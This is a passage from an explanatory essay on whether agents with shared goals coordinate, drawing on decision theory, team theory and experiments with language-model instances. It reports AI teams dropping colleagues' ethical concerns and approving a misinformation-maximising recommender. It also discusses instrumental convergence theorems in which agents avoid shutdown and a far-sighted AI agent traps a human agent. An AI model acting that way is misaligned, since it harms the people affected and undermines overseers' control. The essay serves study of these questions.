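| Tolerance reduced from 0.1 to 0.01 | 2 times | First term unchanged, second term 100 times |

A task that involves 30 yes-or-no questions has about a billion states, so even for two agents the first term of the upper limit comes to about four billion. A better method might need far fewer messages. But Nayebi proved a lower limit that also grows with $D$ times the prior distance for one broad class of methods, those in which no single bit changes anyone's beliefs too sharply.

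Reaching agreement takes much more computation for agents with limited computing power, which have to estimate one another's beliefs by sampling. In one illustration, two such agents have a common prior, a single task and a tolerance of one half, and must be hard to tell apart from perfect reasoners. The upper limit on the number of basic operations then has more than ten trillion digits. This limit applies to one method and doesn't prove that agreement has to take so long. A separate result shows that sampling methods of this kind can't avoid needing many samples when beliefs differ about rare events. If two agents' priors differ by one part in a million, they may need about a million samples before they exchange their first message.

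Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a small set of values for AI systems instead of trying to encode all human values. This is sensible advice if every value adds to the communication needed for agreement. But agents in this model agree when their estimates of the same objective are close, which is different from being fully aligned. A buyer and a seller could agree in this way about the price a house will fetch, though one wants it low and the other wants it high. So the limits measure how much communication it takes to settle differences in belief. They also describe the worst cases, and two agents that start with the same beliefs may need no messages at all.

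### The right tastes and the wrong beliefs

An AI assistant that has learned what a person wants may still choose differently from that person if it has different beliefs, because in Savage's formula the person's choices depend on $p$ as well as $u$. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of an online shop employee deciding whether to refund a customer for a product that may be defective. She can refund at once, refuse, or ask the customer to return the product for inspection.

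Suppose she values a right decision at 10 if she makes it at once, a right decision at 8 if she waits for an inspection, and a wrong decision at 0. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the customer is telling the truth. Her assistant has learned her tastes exactly but puts the chance at 60 per cent.

| | Refund at once | Refuse | Inspect first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee (90 per cent) | 9 | 1 | 8 | Refund at once |
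| Assistant (60 per cent) | 6 | 4 | 8 | Inspect first |

The assistant can also draw the wrong conclusion about her preferences if it doesn't know her beliefs. Suppose it hasn't yet learned how much she values an inspection, and it sees her refund the customer at once. If it assumes that she also thinks the customer is 60 per cent likely to be honest, it will conclude that an inspection is worth less than 6 to her, when it is really worth 8. If they later agree that another customer is 70 per cent likely to be honest, the assistant will expect her to prefer an immediate refund, worth 7, but she will prefer an inspection.

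Benavoli and colleagues don't need to separate the two because they learn the combined function $\nu$ directly from a person's choices. But an assistant that reproduces her choices may also reproduce her mistakes. If the assistant has a record showing that the customer has made twelve false claims, she would presumably want it to use the record instead of giving a refund at once, as she would. So an assistant that chooses differently from her may still serve her preferences. One way to check is to show her the record and see whether she changes her mind.

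Their paper studies *assistance games*, the standard model of an AI assistant, in which a human and a robot have the same utility function but only the human knows what it is. Researchers can therefore describe two agents with identical payoffs and different information without contradiction. The model assumes the shared payoffs, so it isn't evidence that any real assistant has a person's preferences.

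### Teams with one payoff

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed *team theory*, the economic study of agents with shared goals and separate information. Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. He places team theory between the theory of individual decisions and game theory. Team members have no reason to deceive one another. Pratt and Zeckhauser point out that fully shared interests give them an automatic incentive to cooperate, limited only by the difficulty and cost of passing on information.

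That limit alone can make a team do worse than a single agent. Suppose two players each see a random bit, 0 or 1, and each name a bit. Neither can see the other's bit or answer. They win together or lose together, according to this rule:

| First player sees | Second player sees | To win, their answers must |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | match |
| 0 | 1 | match |
| 1 | 0 | match |
| 1 | 1 | differ |

The players can agree on a plan beforehand, but no plan wins in all four cases. Let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be the first player's answers on seeing 0 and 1, and let $b_0$ and $b_1$ be the second player's. To win every time, they need

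$$a_0 = b_0, \quad a_0 = b_1, \quad a_1 = b_0, \quad a_1 \neq b_1 .$$

The first three conditions make all four answers the same, which contradicts the last. So every plan loses in at least one of the four equally likely cases, and the players can't win more than 75 per cent of the time. They reach 75 per cent if both always answer 0. Choosing between plans at random doesn't help, because the result is an average of plans that each win at most 75 per cent of the time. (Quantum physics allows an exception. Players who share entangled particles can win about 85 per cent of the time.)

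A single agent that sees both bits always wins. It answers 0 and 0 in the first three cases, and 0 and 1 in the last. Two players can also always win if the first may tell the second which bit it saw. The first then always answers 0, and the second answers 1 only when both bits are 1. So the single agent's advantage comes from having both pieces of information, not from being one agent.

The players' preferences are identical with or without the message, and their collective alignment is 1 throughout by Sourbut and colleagues' measures. They lose a quarter of the games even though they have no conflict of interest, hold no false beliefs and carry out the best available plan correctly.

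### Planning for separated agents

Separate information also makes the best plan harder to find. In the two-bit game there are only 16 pairs of plans to compare. If each player saw ten bits and still named one, each would have $2^{1024}$ possible plans, a number with more than 300 digits. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a result by Tsitsiklis and Athans that *team decision problems* of this general kind are NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves all of them efficiently. Some special cases are easier, such as one with normally distributed observations and quadratic costs, where simple linear rules are optimal.

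The difficulty increases when agents act repeatedly. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of two robots pushing a box, which lose time for pushing whenever they stop to communicate. They compared the difficulty of finding the best plan over a limited number of steps in three situations:

| Who acts, and what they see | Complexity class | Time needed in the worst case |
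|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the whole situation | P-complete | Polynomial |
| One agent that sees part of it | PSPACE-complete | Exponential, with known exact methods |
| Two or more agents with one shared reward, each seeing part of it | NEXP-complete | Probably doubly exponential |

Doubly exponential time grows extremely fast. For a problem of size 5, $2^5$ is 32, while $2^{2^5}$ is more than four billion. Bernstein and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time method can solve every problem in the last row.

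The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a huge square floor, with rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. Each of two agents sees a different randomly chosen position on the floor and names a tile for it. The agents lose a point if checking those two positions shows that the tiles could not both belong to one correctly tiled floor. To be sure of never losing a point, both must follow the same correct plan for the whole floor, so finding their best plan is as hard as solving the puzzle. A single agent that saw both positions could name two tiles that fit together.

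This result covers the worst cases, and many practical problems are easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified easier classes of problem, such as those in which the agents' observations are independent, and gave methods that solve some of them in polynomial time. They also found that communication can improve the agents' performance but doesn't change the worst-case difficulty of any class they studied.

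Researchers sometimes analyse a team as if it were one agent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes an exact method for doing this, in which a fictitious coordinator makes the decisions for agents that share part of their history. This does not show that a fully aligned team really is a single agent, because the coordinator knows only what every agent knows, and tells each one how to respond to whatever it observes privately. In the two-bit game without messages, the coordinator would have to choose one of the 16 pairs of plans before either player saw a bit, so it too would win at most 75 per cent of the time.

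## Testing whether a shared goal produces joint action

The players in the two-bit game lost because each had information that the other lacked. Two agents who want the same thing and know the same facts can also fail if neither knows what the other is about to do.

### Two agents and two buttons

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, described two agents called Whiff and Poof. Each has a button and must decide whether to push it, and neither can influence the other's choice. Both want only the best overall outcome, whose value depends on what they do:

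| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

Whiff and Poof rank every outcome and every gamble alike, so they are fully aligned. The best result, worth 10 units, is for both to push. If neither pushes, the value is 6, and either one would lower it to 0 by pushing alone. Each is therefore right not to push, given what the other is doing, even though together they get 4 units less than they could. Both pushing and neither pushing are equilibria.

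The payoffs also produce an equilibrium in which both choose at random. If Poof pushes with probability $p$, Whiff can expect $10p$ from pushing and $6(1-p)$ from not pushing. These are equal when

$$10p = 6(1-p), \qquad p = \tfrac{6}{16} = 0.375 .$$

If each pushes with this probability, neither can gain by changing his own choice. The expected value is then $10 \times 0.375 = 3.75$, which is worse than if neither pushed.

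We can distinguish this kind of failure from a conflict of interest by asking what each agent would do if it controlled both agents' actions. Whiff and Poof would each push both buttons. The two self-driving cars would choose differently, because each would send the other car to the beachfront.

### Why each can choose well and still fail

Whiff should push if he thinks there is more than a 37.5 per cent chance that Poof will. But what Poof does depends on what he expects of Whiff, which depends on what he thinks Whiff expects of him, and so on. The rule "do whatever is best given the other's choice" provides no starting point.

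Regan considered several solutions, including the reply that pushing is obviously right. He accepted that it may be, but pointed out that the rule doesn't make it obvious, since both agents also follow the rule when neither pushes.

Another is for each agent to treat the other's choices as equally likely. Pushing is then worth 5 and not pushing is worth 3, so both push. But this works only because of the particular numbers. Regan changed them slightly:

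| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 5 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

Whiff now expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, so he pushes. Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing, so he doesn't. They get 5, half of what they could have had and less than if neither had pushed.

Even an agreement to push may not be enough to ensure that both agents push. If Poof breaks it, Whiff does best to break it too, so there is still an equilibrium in which neither pushes. The philosophers Peter Singer and J. L. Mackie argued that an agreement would make each agent at least slightly more inclined to expect the other to push, and that these expectations would then reinforce each other. Regan replied that they had given no good reason to expect even the slight initial effect. Such an agreement would usually work between people, but people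 have a habit of keeping their word as well as a shared goal.

### What shared aims rule out

Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that shared aims do prevent one kind of collective failure. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who each serve their own aims do worse by those aims than if both had cooperated. This can't happen to agents with the same aim:

1. Take the combination of choices that achieves the shared aim best.
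2. If one agent could improve on it by changing its own choice, it would not be the best combination.
3. So in the best combination, every agent is already doing the best it can, given what the others do.

Agents with a shared aim therefore never have to act against that aim to reach the best outcome, and once they reach it, none of them has a reason to change its action. Regan reached the same conclusion. But the argument doesn't show that they will reach the best outcome, because there may also be a worse combination of actions that no agent can improve on by changing only its own.

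This answers part of the argument that only a single decision-maker can be sure of coordinated action. Whiff and Poof can fail where one agent with both buttons would not. But their preferences are identical whether they get 10 or 6, so this is a failure of capability, in Sourbut and colleagues' terms.

### Options that stand out

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that when the payoffs don't settle what to do, people often coordinate by choosing a *focal point*, an option that stands out to everyone involved. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who win a prize only if they choose the same number from 1 to 100. If they chose at random, they would match 1% of the time. But people often choose 1, 50 or 100, and two people who chose at random among those three would match a third of the time.

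In Regan's example, pushing may stand out because 10 is the highest number in the table. The friends who want to meet at a station have no such clue, because they don't mind which entrance they use. They will probably meet if both think of the main entrance. If one always arrives by taxi and thinks first of the taxi rank, they may miss each other. So a focal point depends on what the agents have in common besides their goal, such as a culture or a history.

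Aharon and colleagues tested whether language models find the same options salient as people do. They used 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told simply to pick an answer, the models agreed with one another more often than people did. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as the people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than those in Nottingham. The models relied more on the order and regularity of the options, while people also drew on cultural meaning.

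More reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote increasingly elaborate justifications and then chose the first option on the list, although the researchers had shuffled the order. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans did help, bringing the models up to human performance or beyond in both cities.

### Asking "what should we do?"

The theory of *team reasoning*, developed by Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden, gives a different answer by changing the question each agent asks. Whiff has been asking "what should I do, given what Poof will probably do?", but he can instead ask "what should we do?" *What Is Team Reasoning?* gives Bacharach's definition, in which a team reasoner works out the best feasible combination of actions for the whole team and then does her part in it. The best combination is for both to push, so Whiff pushes.

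*Team reasoning* (Colman and Gold, 2017) describes theories in which people are sometimes motivated to maximise the group's payoff and also use a different way of reasoning from their preferences to their decisions. This would change both the motivation and the reasoning of players in a prisoner's dilemma, but only the reasoning of Whiff and Poof, who already want the same thing.

Team reasoning is risky, however, because the outcome is 0 if Whiff pushes and Poof doesn't. Suppose Whiff thinks there is a probability $q$ that Poof is a team reasoner, and expects him not to push otherwise. Pushing is then worth $10q$ and not pushing is worth $6(1-q)$, so Whiff should push only if $q$ is above 0.375.

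Regan built a safeguard against this into his theory, *co-operative utilitarianism*. Each agent first identifies who else is willing and able to cooperate, then does its part in the best plan for that group, taking everyone else's behaviour as given. If Poof is uncooperative and won't push, Whiff doesn't push either, and they get 6. If both are cooperators and recognise each other, they get 10. A commenter on the blog essay *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010) pointed out that the safeguard takes time. If the buttons work only briefly, two cooperators may still be identifying each other when the chance to push has passed.

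### Does team reasoning make one agent out of two?

Decision theory usually assumes that each person acts on her own preferences and beliefs, but a smaller literature counts teams as agents, as Gold and Sugden explain in *Theories of Team Agency*. According to *What Is Team Reasoning?*, Sugden proposed that people form a team only to the extent that they see themselves as belonging to one. If so, Whiff and Poof might be one agent when they push their buttons and two when they choose their lunch.

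In the discussion of the 2010 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that "ought" can apply to a set of agents. On this view, the pair ought to push both buttons, even if it isn't true that Whiff as an individual ought to push. Someone replied that only individuals make decisions, so it is hard to see what force an "ought" has when it applies to a set.

The individual view describes the mechanics better. Whiff and Poof each do their own team reasoning, and Whiff's conclusion has no effect on Poof's hand. If Poof reasons incorrectly, Whiff pushes alone. One agent with two buttons could also make mistakes, but it wouldn't have to guess whether its other hand was a team reasoner.

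Someone who prefers the team view still can't use it to show that full alignment requires being one agent. Whiff and Poof have the same preferences before either thinks about what "we" should do, and they keep those preferences if neither ever does. So even if team reasoning made them one agent, they were already fully aligned before that.

### Two copies and two doors

Being alike can make coordination harder. Suppose two robots have to search a building with a left door and a right door, and they succeed only if they go through different doors. They are exact copies with the same goal. They see the same scene and can't communicate, and neither can tell which of the two it is.

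If their program contains no randomness, both choose the same door and they always fail. If each chooses the left door with probability $p$, independently of the other, their chance of success is

$$2p(1-p),$$

which is never more than one half, and reaches one half when $p$ is 0.5. Now paint a 1 on one robot and a 2 on the other, and give both the rule "robot 1 goes left, robot 2 goes right". They succeed every time. The numbers make no difference to their preferences.

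Regan used a similar case against the idea that agents in the same position should do the same thing. The outcome is worth 3 if both agents push, 4 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. Identical agents who don't randomize get at most 3. If each independently pushes with probability 0.8, they can expect 3.2, the most that any shared probability achieves. Two agents who can agree on which one of them will push get 4.

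*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) studies the two-door problem in teams of AI agents that share a single policy. Without randomness, messages don't solve the problem, because identical copies would send each other identical messages. But one round of messages is usually enough if each copy first generates a string of random bits. The copy with the higher string can then take the left door. With ten bits each, two copies have a 1 in 1,024 chance of generating the same string. The agents could also choose in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, but a larger team would then need more rounds, and something has to determine who goes first.

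So whether being identical helps depends on the task. Two copies of Whiff that know they will choose alike can ignore the outcomes worth 0, and will prefer the outcome worth 10 to the one worth 6. But the two robots get stuck at one door because they choose alike.

Agents that trained separately have another problem, because they may have learned different conventions. Suppose one team of two robots has learned that the lower-numbered robot goes left and the other goes right, while a second team has learned the reverse. Each team always succeeds on its own. But if robot 1 comes from the first team and robot 2 from the second, both go left and they always fail, even though they are distinguishable and have the same goal.

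Agents that share a goal can still fail to coordinate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and rely on one another's hints. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2020 paper by Hu and colleagues for the finding that agents trained by reinforcement learning do much worse with separately trained partners than with copies of themselves. A hint that means "play this card" to one agent may mean something else to another, even though both want the highest score.

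### Instances of one language model

Language models can be used to test how much sameness helps, since a developer can run many instances of one model. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had instances of thirteen models play each other once, without communication, and told them that the other players were running the same model. A score of 1 meant the best joint outcome, −1 the worst, and 0 the result of the worst equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy.

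In two-player games, most models gained from being alike when they had to choose the same action. When they had to choose different actions, several open-weight models scored below −0.5. In the two-door problem, that score would mean the robots succeed less than a quarter of the time, whereas they would succeed half the time if each tossed a coin.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 when the players had to choose differently. Two exact copies with identical prompts couldn't do this reliably, so something probably distinguished the instances. The experiment set them up as Player 1 and Player 2, which would be enough to distinguish them if the model could see which player it was. But Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the other models' failures to the lack of any such cue.

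Larger groups did worse. In games with four to six players, the open-weight model Gemma 4 e4B scored 0.13 on coordination with two possible actions and −0.12 with three. The researchers didn't test the two most capable models in these games, because of the cost.

*Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a *symmetry trap*, in which instances of one model fail both to divide targets among themselves and to choose the same target when they should. Adding randomness or a public role doesn't separate them enough to divide the targets, and trying to predict one another leads them to choose different targets when they need to agree. The paper reports better results when agents reason from the scene they all see.

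Talking doesn't remove the difficulty either. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) measured how much worse eleven models did when two copies worked together than when one worked alone. Part of the loss came from piecing together scattered information, which is hard even for a single copy, but coordination between the copies accounted for 80 to 86 per cent. Changing the prompt recovered a substantial part of the loss, so the copies were capable of doing better.

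### Partners from the same model and from different ones

Similar models have an advantage in matching tasks. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family agreed on answers substantially more often than models in a mixed group did, because their outputs varied less.

When a task also requires skill, the partner's ability can matter more than whether it is the same model. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* put one Grok 3 Mini into teams of o4-mini playing Hanabi. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini average 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini average 11.3. The mixed teams scored between these averages, so o4-mini did better with a different model on its team than with only copies of itself, though the paper calls this evidence preliminary.

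*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) gave pairs of models a maze to solve together. OpenAI's o3 did worse with a weaker partner than with another o3, even though it could veto bad moves. With GPT-4.1-mini as its partner, o3 averaged a score of 0.77 when it opened the conversation and 0.62 when its partner did. In one conversation that GPT-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly copied its partner's way of describing the maze and stopped trying to establish a complete shared map.

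In *GPTNT* (2026), one model looks at a bomb and defuses it while another gives instructions from a manual. Across 25 pairings, the results depended more on which model defused the bomb than on which one read the manual. Comparing pairs of the same model with pairs of different models can therefore mislead unless the comparison accounts for which model has which role.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that cooperation depended on the partner, in games where the players' interests conflict. Large models cooperated with other large models as reliably as with copies of themselves. Pairs that included one much smaller model almost always ended in mutual defection, because the small model defected and the larger one defected in response.

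A model may also behave differently because it *believes* its partner is a copy. Long and Teplica tested this in *The AI in the Mirror* with a game in which two players receive 10 points each round and may put some into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally, so each point a player contributes returns only 0.8 to that player but adds 1.6 to the total. The experimenters falsely told some models that they were playing against themselves.

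When both players were told to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 points less per round if told its partner was GPT-4o than if told only that its partner was an AI. When both were told to be selfish, it contributed about 3 points more. With reworded instructions and fewer reminders, the differences kept the same direction but shrank to about 0.5 and 0.1 points. So telling a model that it is playing with itself can change what it does, but doesn't reliably increase cooperation, and the effect depends a lot on the wording.

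### Organisations of AI agents

A group of agents working on a larger task may not pursue a goal that each member would pursue alone. Researchers at Anthropic tested this for ethical conduct by comparing a single model with a team of instances of the same model (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*). "Aligned" here means following the developer's published principles, not having the same preferences as another agent.

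They used twelve tasks in which business success conflicted with those principles:

- **Ten consultancy tasks.** A team of managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based each task on conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against. A language model graded the proposals for business value and for ethics.
- **Two software tasks.** A project manager divided the work among programmers, who approved one another's code. One team built a news recommender that would get more views by promoting misinformation. The other wrote a policy for treating hospital patients who might have sepsis, where missing cases saved money.

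With Claude Opus 4.1, teams achieved more for the business than single agents did but scored lower on ethics. In one task, a bank wanted to make more profit from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report that the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, whom it saw as victims of predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team proposed loans for people in low-income areas, with automatic refinancing offers, and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

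Single agents refused more often than teams, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap in their ethics scores. On the seven-point scale, the gap was 2.92 points with refusals included and 2.27 without them. Human raters, who judged 74 proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent wrote them, also found the teams' proposals less ethical, averaging 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents.

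Shen and colleagues found two main causes in the transcripts. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, such as making financial projections, and the agents doing them didn't consider the ethics of the whole plan. Some agents raised concerns, but others ignored their emails and then left them out of later ones. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the code. One agent that had written a fairly balanced recommender still approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

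All the members of a team had the same weights and worked on the same project, but they may still have had different goals. A programmer whose instructions mention only the number of views may be pursuing a different goal from one whose instructions also mention accuracy. To test whether the gap comes from different goals or from fully aligned agents failing to coordinate, one could give every member the complete brief and see whether the gap remains. One could also ask each member which final proposal it would choose if it could decide alone, as with Whiff and Poof.

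The gap also varied between models. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the teams' ethical disadvantage (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. In the news task it stayed at 0.14, because the newer model made single agents and teams more cautious by the same amount. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed a gap in only some tasks, and its single agents already scored low on ethics. Shen and colleagues also tried 90 organisations of 3 to 16 agents. They found that the structure made little difference and that simple forms of review didn't close the gap. Anyone who wants to know how a team will behave therefore has to test that team, even after testing its underlying model.

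## Checking whether the alignment lasts

Two agents can agree about everything they face today and disagree next month. Sometimes this happens because their preferences have changed, and sometimes because a shortage has exposed an existing difference that nobody had noticed.

### Two charities and one crane

An agent's *terminal goals* are the things it wants for their own sake, and its *instrumental goals* are the things it wants as a means to those. Suppose one charity wants a village to have a clinic, another wants it to have a school, and neither cares about the other's project. Each building needs the village's only crane for six months.

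If the crane is available for a year, the village gets both buildings, which is the best outcome for both charities. If the rains stop all work after six months, it can get only one. The charities rank "clinic only" and "school only" in opposite orders, so their individual alignment over those two outcomes is 0. Their alignment over all four outcomes (both buildings, clinic only, school only, or neither) is still 0.29, as it was before anyone knew about the rains.

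Fully aligned charities would agree even in a shortage. If both valued the clinic at 5 and the school at 3, both would send the crane to the clinic. So asking two agents what they would do in a shortage is a good test of whether they share a goal or have different goals that don't conflict when there is enough for both.

### Measuring competition for the means

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied this kind of competition with two simulated agents that move around a small grid. Agent H stands for a human and Agent A for a powerful AI. The experiments measure how useful a position is to an agent, averaged over many possible goals. This measure, called POWER, comes from earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives their formula for a single agent:

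$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E\big[V^*(s) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for being in position $s$, and $V^*(s)$ is the total reward the agent can collect from there if it acts as well as possible. A reward one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. $E$ is the average over randomly drawn goals.

For an agent that cares almost only about its next step, POWER is roughly the average of the best reward within reach. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, this average is 0.67 with two cells in reach and 0.8 with four. A junction is therefore worth more on average than a dead end when we don't know what the agent will want.

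With two agents, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a goal for each agent.
2. Train H to pursue its goal while A moves at random.
3. Freeze H's behaviour, and train A to pursue its own goal around it.
4. Repeat for many pairs of goals, and average the future reward that each agent can expect from each combination of positions.

This order represents an AI that learns so much faster than a human that the human seems to stand still. To vary how closely the goals matched, the researchers gave both agents the same goal with some probability and drew separate goals otherwise. That probability equals the correlation between their goals. They then calculated how closely the two agents' POWER rose and fell together across positions.

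| Setting | Correlation of goals | Correlation of POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 grid, identical goals | 1 | 1 |
| 3 × 3 grid, partly aligned goals | about 0.2 | about 0 |
| 3 × 3 grid, unrelated goals | 0 | about −0.5 |
| Maze of 31 cells, unrelated goals, short-sighted agents | 0 | −0.54 |
| The same maze, far-sighted agents | 0 | −0.32 |

When the agents had unrelated goals, positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. The agents on the small grid could pass through each other, so neither could block the other. They still clashed because each agent's rewards depended on where both stood. Agents with goals about separate things might clash less.

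When the agents had identical goals, they no longer competed. They always received the same reward at the same time, so every position was equally useful to both. H had slightly more POWER when A was in the centre and H was in a corner (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914), because A could adapt to H but H could not adapt to A.

Harris and Suo then stopped the agents from sharing a cell in the maze. The correlation became −0.45 for both kinds of agent, which was better than before for short-sighted agents and worse for far-sighted ones. Short-sighted agents both did better by keeping apart, but a far-sighted A could gain by trapping H in a dead-end corridor. Trapping H became valuable fairly abruptly once $\gamma$ rose above about 0.9, so a longer planning horizon can create a conflict between agents even when their goals stay the same.

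These were tiny worlds in which one agent dominated by design. The researchers pointed out that the 0.2 threshold also depends on how they mixed identical and separate goals. Correlation is a crude measure of shared goals, because A's favourite outcome can be H's worst even when the overall correlation is high.

### Two builders who want the same house

A reader asked the researchers whether agents with identical goals might start competing again if they knew less about each other. Suppose two builders want exactly the same house, but neither can see how the other thinks. Each might decide that the house is safer if he survives, and start using up resources to protect himself. The researchers replied that they could conclude little about this from their model, because in it A had complete information about H's behaviour and H learned as if A didn't exist.

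For example, Mara and Joel both value the right house at 1 and anything else at 0. Only one of them can be in charge of the site. Each thinks the house has a 90 per cent chance of turning out right if they are in charge and an 80 per cent chance if the other is.

They will toss a coin for control unless exactly one of them fences off the site office, in which case that person takes charge. Each fence uses materials and lowers the chance of success by 3 percentage points. By Mara's estimates, the chance of getting the right house is:

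| | Joel builds no fence | Joel builds a fence |
|---|---|---|
| **Mara builds no fence** | 85% | 77% |
| **Mara builds a fence** | 87% | 79% |

By their own estimates, Mara and Joel each do better by building a fence, whatever the other does. So both build fences, and each expects a 79 per cent chance when they could have had 85 per cent if neither had built one. This is a prisoner's dilemma between two people who want the same thing. Parfit's argument that shared aims rule this out depends on the agents also agreeing about what their choices will lead to.

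Now suppose a surveyor they both trust puts the chance at 90 per cent if Mara takes charge and 80 per cent if Joel does. Joel then wants Mara to take charge, and neither wants a fence. Only the estimates have changed, so the estimates caused the conflict. If Joel had instead wanted to be the one who built the house, the surveyor's figures would not have ended the conflict.

Doubt about the other agent's goal has the same effect. Mara might think Joel is as skilled as she is, but also think there is a one in nine chance that he secretly wants a different house. Eight ninths of 90 per cent is 80 per cent, so she would build the same fence. Fully aligned agents can therefore fight because they can't tell that they are aligned.

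The conflict also requires that only one of them can be in charge. If each could build the house independently, both would put the chance that at least one succeeded at $1 - 0.1 \times 0.2$, or 98 per cent. Mara would then have a good reason to protect Joel as well as herself.

### Do agents seek power whatever they want?

The builders' reasoning is a special case of *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with almost any terminal goal will pursue certain means, such as survival, resources and power. If the claim is true, agents with different goals will often be rivals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) found some truth in the claim about power but doubted how much it predicts.

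In Tarsney's framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of gambles over outcomes. If one option offers every gamble that another does and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose it. But real options can seldom be compared this way, and Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of options by power can predict such choices in general. A version of his example has four outcomes and two options. "Veto" lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. "Boost" lets the agent raise the chance of one outcome to a half and gives the others a sixth each.

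| Agent | Value of Veto | Value of Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with every outcome but one | 1 | 0.83 |
| Happy with only one outcome | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Predicting the choice requires knowing something about the agent's goal. The prediction is easier when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power helps with almost any goal.

One agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings and would all give way if anyone suggested different ones, so each of them has absolute power over the order. He thinks one agent's power comes at least partly at another's expense when they want different things and won't defer to one another. The case of the builders shows that agents who want the same thing can also become rivals if their beliefs differ.

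Thorstad objects that an agent might not pursue power even if power would help it, let alone pursue enough of it to disempower humanity. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

Thorstad also criticises the theorems of Turner and colleagues, which cover all the ways of reassigning an agent's rewards among the possible states. Under most reassignments, the agent does better by keeping its options open, and so by avoiding shutdown, which the model represents as a single state that the agent can never leave. But suppose designers replaced that state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent could only count sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to go there and stay. Thorstad adds that counting the reassignments that favour an action is little help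 in predicting what a particular agent, whose goals were shaped by training, will do.

This criticism also limits what the grid experiments can show. A correlation of −0.5 is an average over random goals, so we can't tell from it whether a particular pair of agents will compete. We would learn more by asking those two agents about a shortage.

### One agent on two days

An agent can also disagree with itself. Suppose a woman counts any delayed reward at half its value, however long the delay. She can have 10 units tomorrow or 15 the day after.

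| | 10 tomorrow | 15 in two days | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged today | 5 | 7.5 | Wait for the 15 |
| Judged tomorrow | 10 | 7.5 | Take the 10 |

This is *present bias*. She learns nothing overnight and applies the same rule on both days, but "now" refers to a different day each time. Similarly, "you" refers to a different program in each copy of the trading program. Her preferences today and tomorrow over these two outcomes are opposite, so their individual alignment is 0. Today she would give up as much as 2.5 units to make sure she waits.

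Discounting doesn't have to cause this conflict. If each extra day of waiting reduces a reward's value by 20 per cent, the options are worth 8 and 9.6 today, and 10 and 12 tomorrow. She prefers to wait on both days. In general, her utilities are then related by

$$u_{\text{today}} = r_{\text{today}} + 0.8\,u_{\text{tomorrow}},$$

where $r_{\text{today}}$ is the reward she receives today. Once that reward is settled, it is a constant, so one utility function is a positive affine transformation of the other. Her two selves are fully aligned about everything still to come. The economist Robert Strotz found in 1955 that only discounting at a constant rate keeps an agent's plans consistent in this way. Experiments have repeatedly found that people and other animals discount differently.

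These two cases are a problem for the view that full alignment and identity always go together. If the woman is one agent on both days, present bias shows that being the same agent doesn't guarantee full alignment. If her selves on different days count as different agents, constant discounting shows that different agents can be fully aligned, at least about the future.

### Selves that distrust each other

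A person's selves on different days can fail each other even when they share a goal. Suppose Omar has a project that needs two days' work. It is worth 10 units to him if he works on both days and nothing otherwise, and the effort of each day's work leaves him 3 units worse off. Finishing the project would therefore leave him 4 units better off overall, and he agrees with this assessment on both days.

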